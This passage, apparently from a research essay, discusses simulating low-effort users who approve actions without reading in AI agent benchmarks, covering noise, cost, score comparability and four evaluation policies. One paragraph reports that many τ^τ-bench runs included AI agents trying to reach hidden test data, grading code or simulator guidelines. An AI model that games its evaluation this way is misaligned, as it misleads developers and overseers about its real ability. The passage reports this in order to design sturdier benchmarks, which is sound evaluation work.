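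Simulated carelessness may also be exaggerated. Zhu and colleagues found that language models take handwritten instructions about behaviour to unnatural extremes, which vary widely from one model to another. This is a serious problem for persona prompts, but it matters less if a program decides when the user approves without reading, because a plain "yes" leaves little to exaggerate. The program could still make users approve too often, so the results aren't a forecast of how agents would perform with real users, even if each "yes" is realistic.

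Simulating more kinds of user makes a benchmark noisier and more expensive to run. When Seshadri and colleagues added a single instruction to limit polite phrases, 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, but much of that movement could be chance. If each task again had five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% would get a different number of successes with and without the instruction about three quarters of the time, even if the instruction had no effect. Overall success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

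Costs are harder to dismiss. Testing one configuration on τ^τ-bench costs roughly $3,000, so its designers ran each build only once. Most benchmarks are cheaper, and running the same tasks with both kinds of user also saves money. If success rates are p₁ and p₂, and results on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference for one pair of conversations is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

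Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with cooperative users and 60% with low-effort users, and its results with the two kinds of user on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference between the two results is then about 0.20, compared with 0.40 if each kind of user is given different, unrelated tasks. Measuring the drop in success rate to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, therefore takes about 80 tasks with each kind of user instead of about 155.

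Changing the users would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Benchmark designers can avoid this by keeping the original users and reporting low-effort results separately. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, so existing scores are already less comparable than they look.

Developers may train their agents to suit the simulator's quirks, as they can with cooperative simulators, and AI systems may try this without being asked. On τ^τ-bench, between 17% and 42% of runs, depending on the software used, included an attempt to find hidden test data, grading code or material such as the simulator's guidelines. None succeeded, because the designers had kept the answers out of the system's reach. The designers are also keeping a second set of 53 tasks private. Testing with several simulators that developers can't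 train on would also help. *LOGIGEN* recommends more varied simulators, and Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators gave results in the same direction as their study with people.

The most difficult objection to answer is that nobody knows the right share of low-effort users, and the share can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of attentive users and 40% of low-effort ones, while agent B succeeds with 76% and 60%. If s is the share of low-effort users, A has the higher average when

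80 − 40s > 76 − 16s,

or when s is below about 17%. A benchmark that mixed in 10% would rank A first, and one that mixed in 20% would rank B first.

Real conversations can supply some of the missing rates. *UserSWE* sets the frequencies of its personas from real coding sessions. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes creating a population of simulated users either by sampling profiles of real people or by generating new profiles from patterns learned across many users. Both methods depend on what users write, so neither can show how often users approve something without reading it.

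### Four policies

| Policy | What it can show | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave low-effort users out | Whether the agent can do the task when the user cooperates | Ranking models and finding faults in tool use |
| Mix them in at an estimated rate | Expected success with a particular population | Forecasting results for a product whose users the developer has measured |
| Run a separate stress test | How much performance drops, and which mistakes cause it | Comparing robustness and checking a new version before release |
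| Check a smaller set with real people | Whether the simulated failures occur in practice | Approving a deployment, especially one that allows irreversible actions |

It is reasonable to leave out low-effort users when a benchmark is meant to compare how well models follow company rules or use tools. The benchmark's description should then say that the simulated users were cooperative, because readers may otherwise expect a success rate of 80% to hold for real customers.

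Mixing low-effort users in with the others gives a single, easy-to-use score, and it is the right approach for a company that knows its customers. An airline could plant harmless errors in a sample of conversations, estimate how many customers miss them, and set the share of low-effort users to match. A public benchmark has no specific customer population to measure. If it used 10% because roughly that many survey panel respondents are careless, its score would look more precise than it is.

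For a public benchmark, a separate stress test is the best of the four options. It doesn't need the true share of low-effort users, because it measures what happens when the agent meets one. *τ-Emotion-Bench* has a suitable design. It keeps the task and the conditions for success fixed, so a lower score comes from the change in the user. The test should include errors that a careless user will approve and report harmful actions separately from the drop in success. It can't show how often the failures will happen, so a poor result is a reason to investigate an agent rather than proof that it is unfit for use.

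Of these policies, only testing with real people can show whether simulated carelessness resembles real carelessness. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) calls live human testing the "gold standard" but says it is too expensive for continuous training and feedback. Deployment decisions require it less often than training does. Participants should have something to gain from a correct result. They shouldn't know that the test concerns attention, because they would then read more carefully than customers do.

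Even a fairly large test with human users can miss rare harm. If 300 conversations produce no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If only 30 of those conversations involved low-effort users, the rate for that group could be nearly 10%. A company whose agent can cancel flights or delete files would therefore do better to plant errors in a test system, where a careless approval can't hurt anyone, than to wait for harm to occur by chance.
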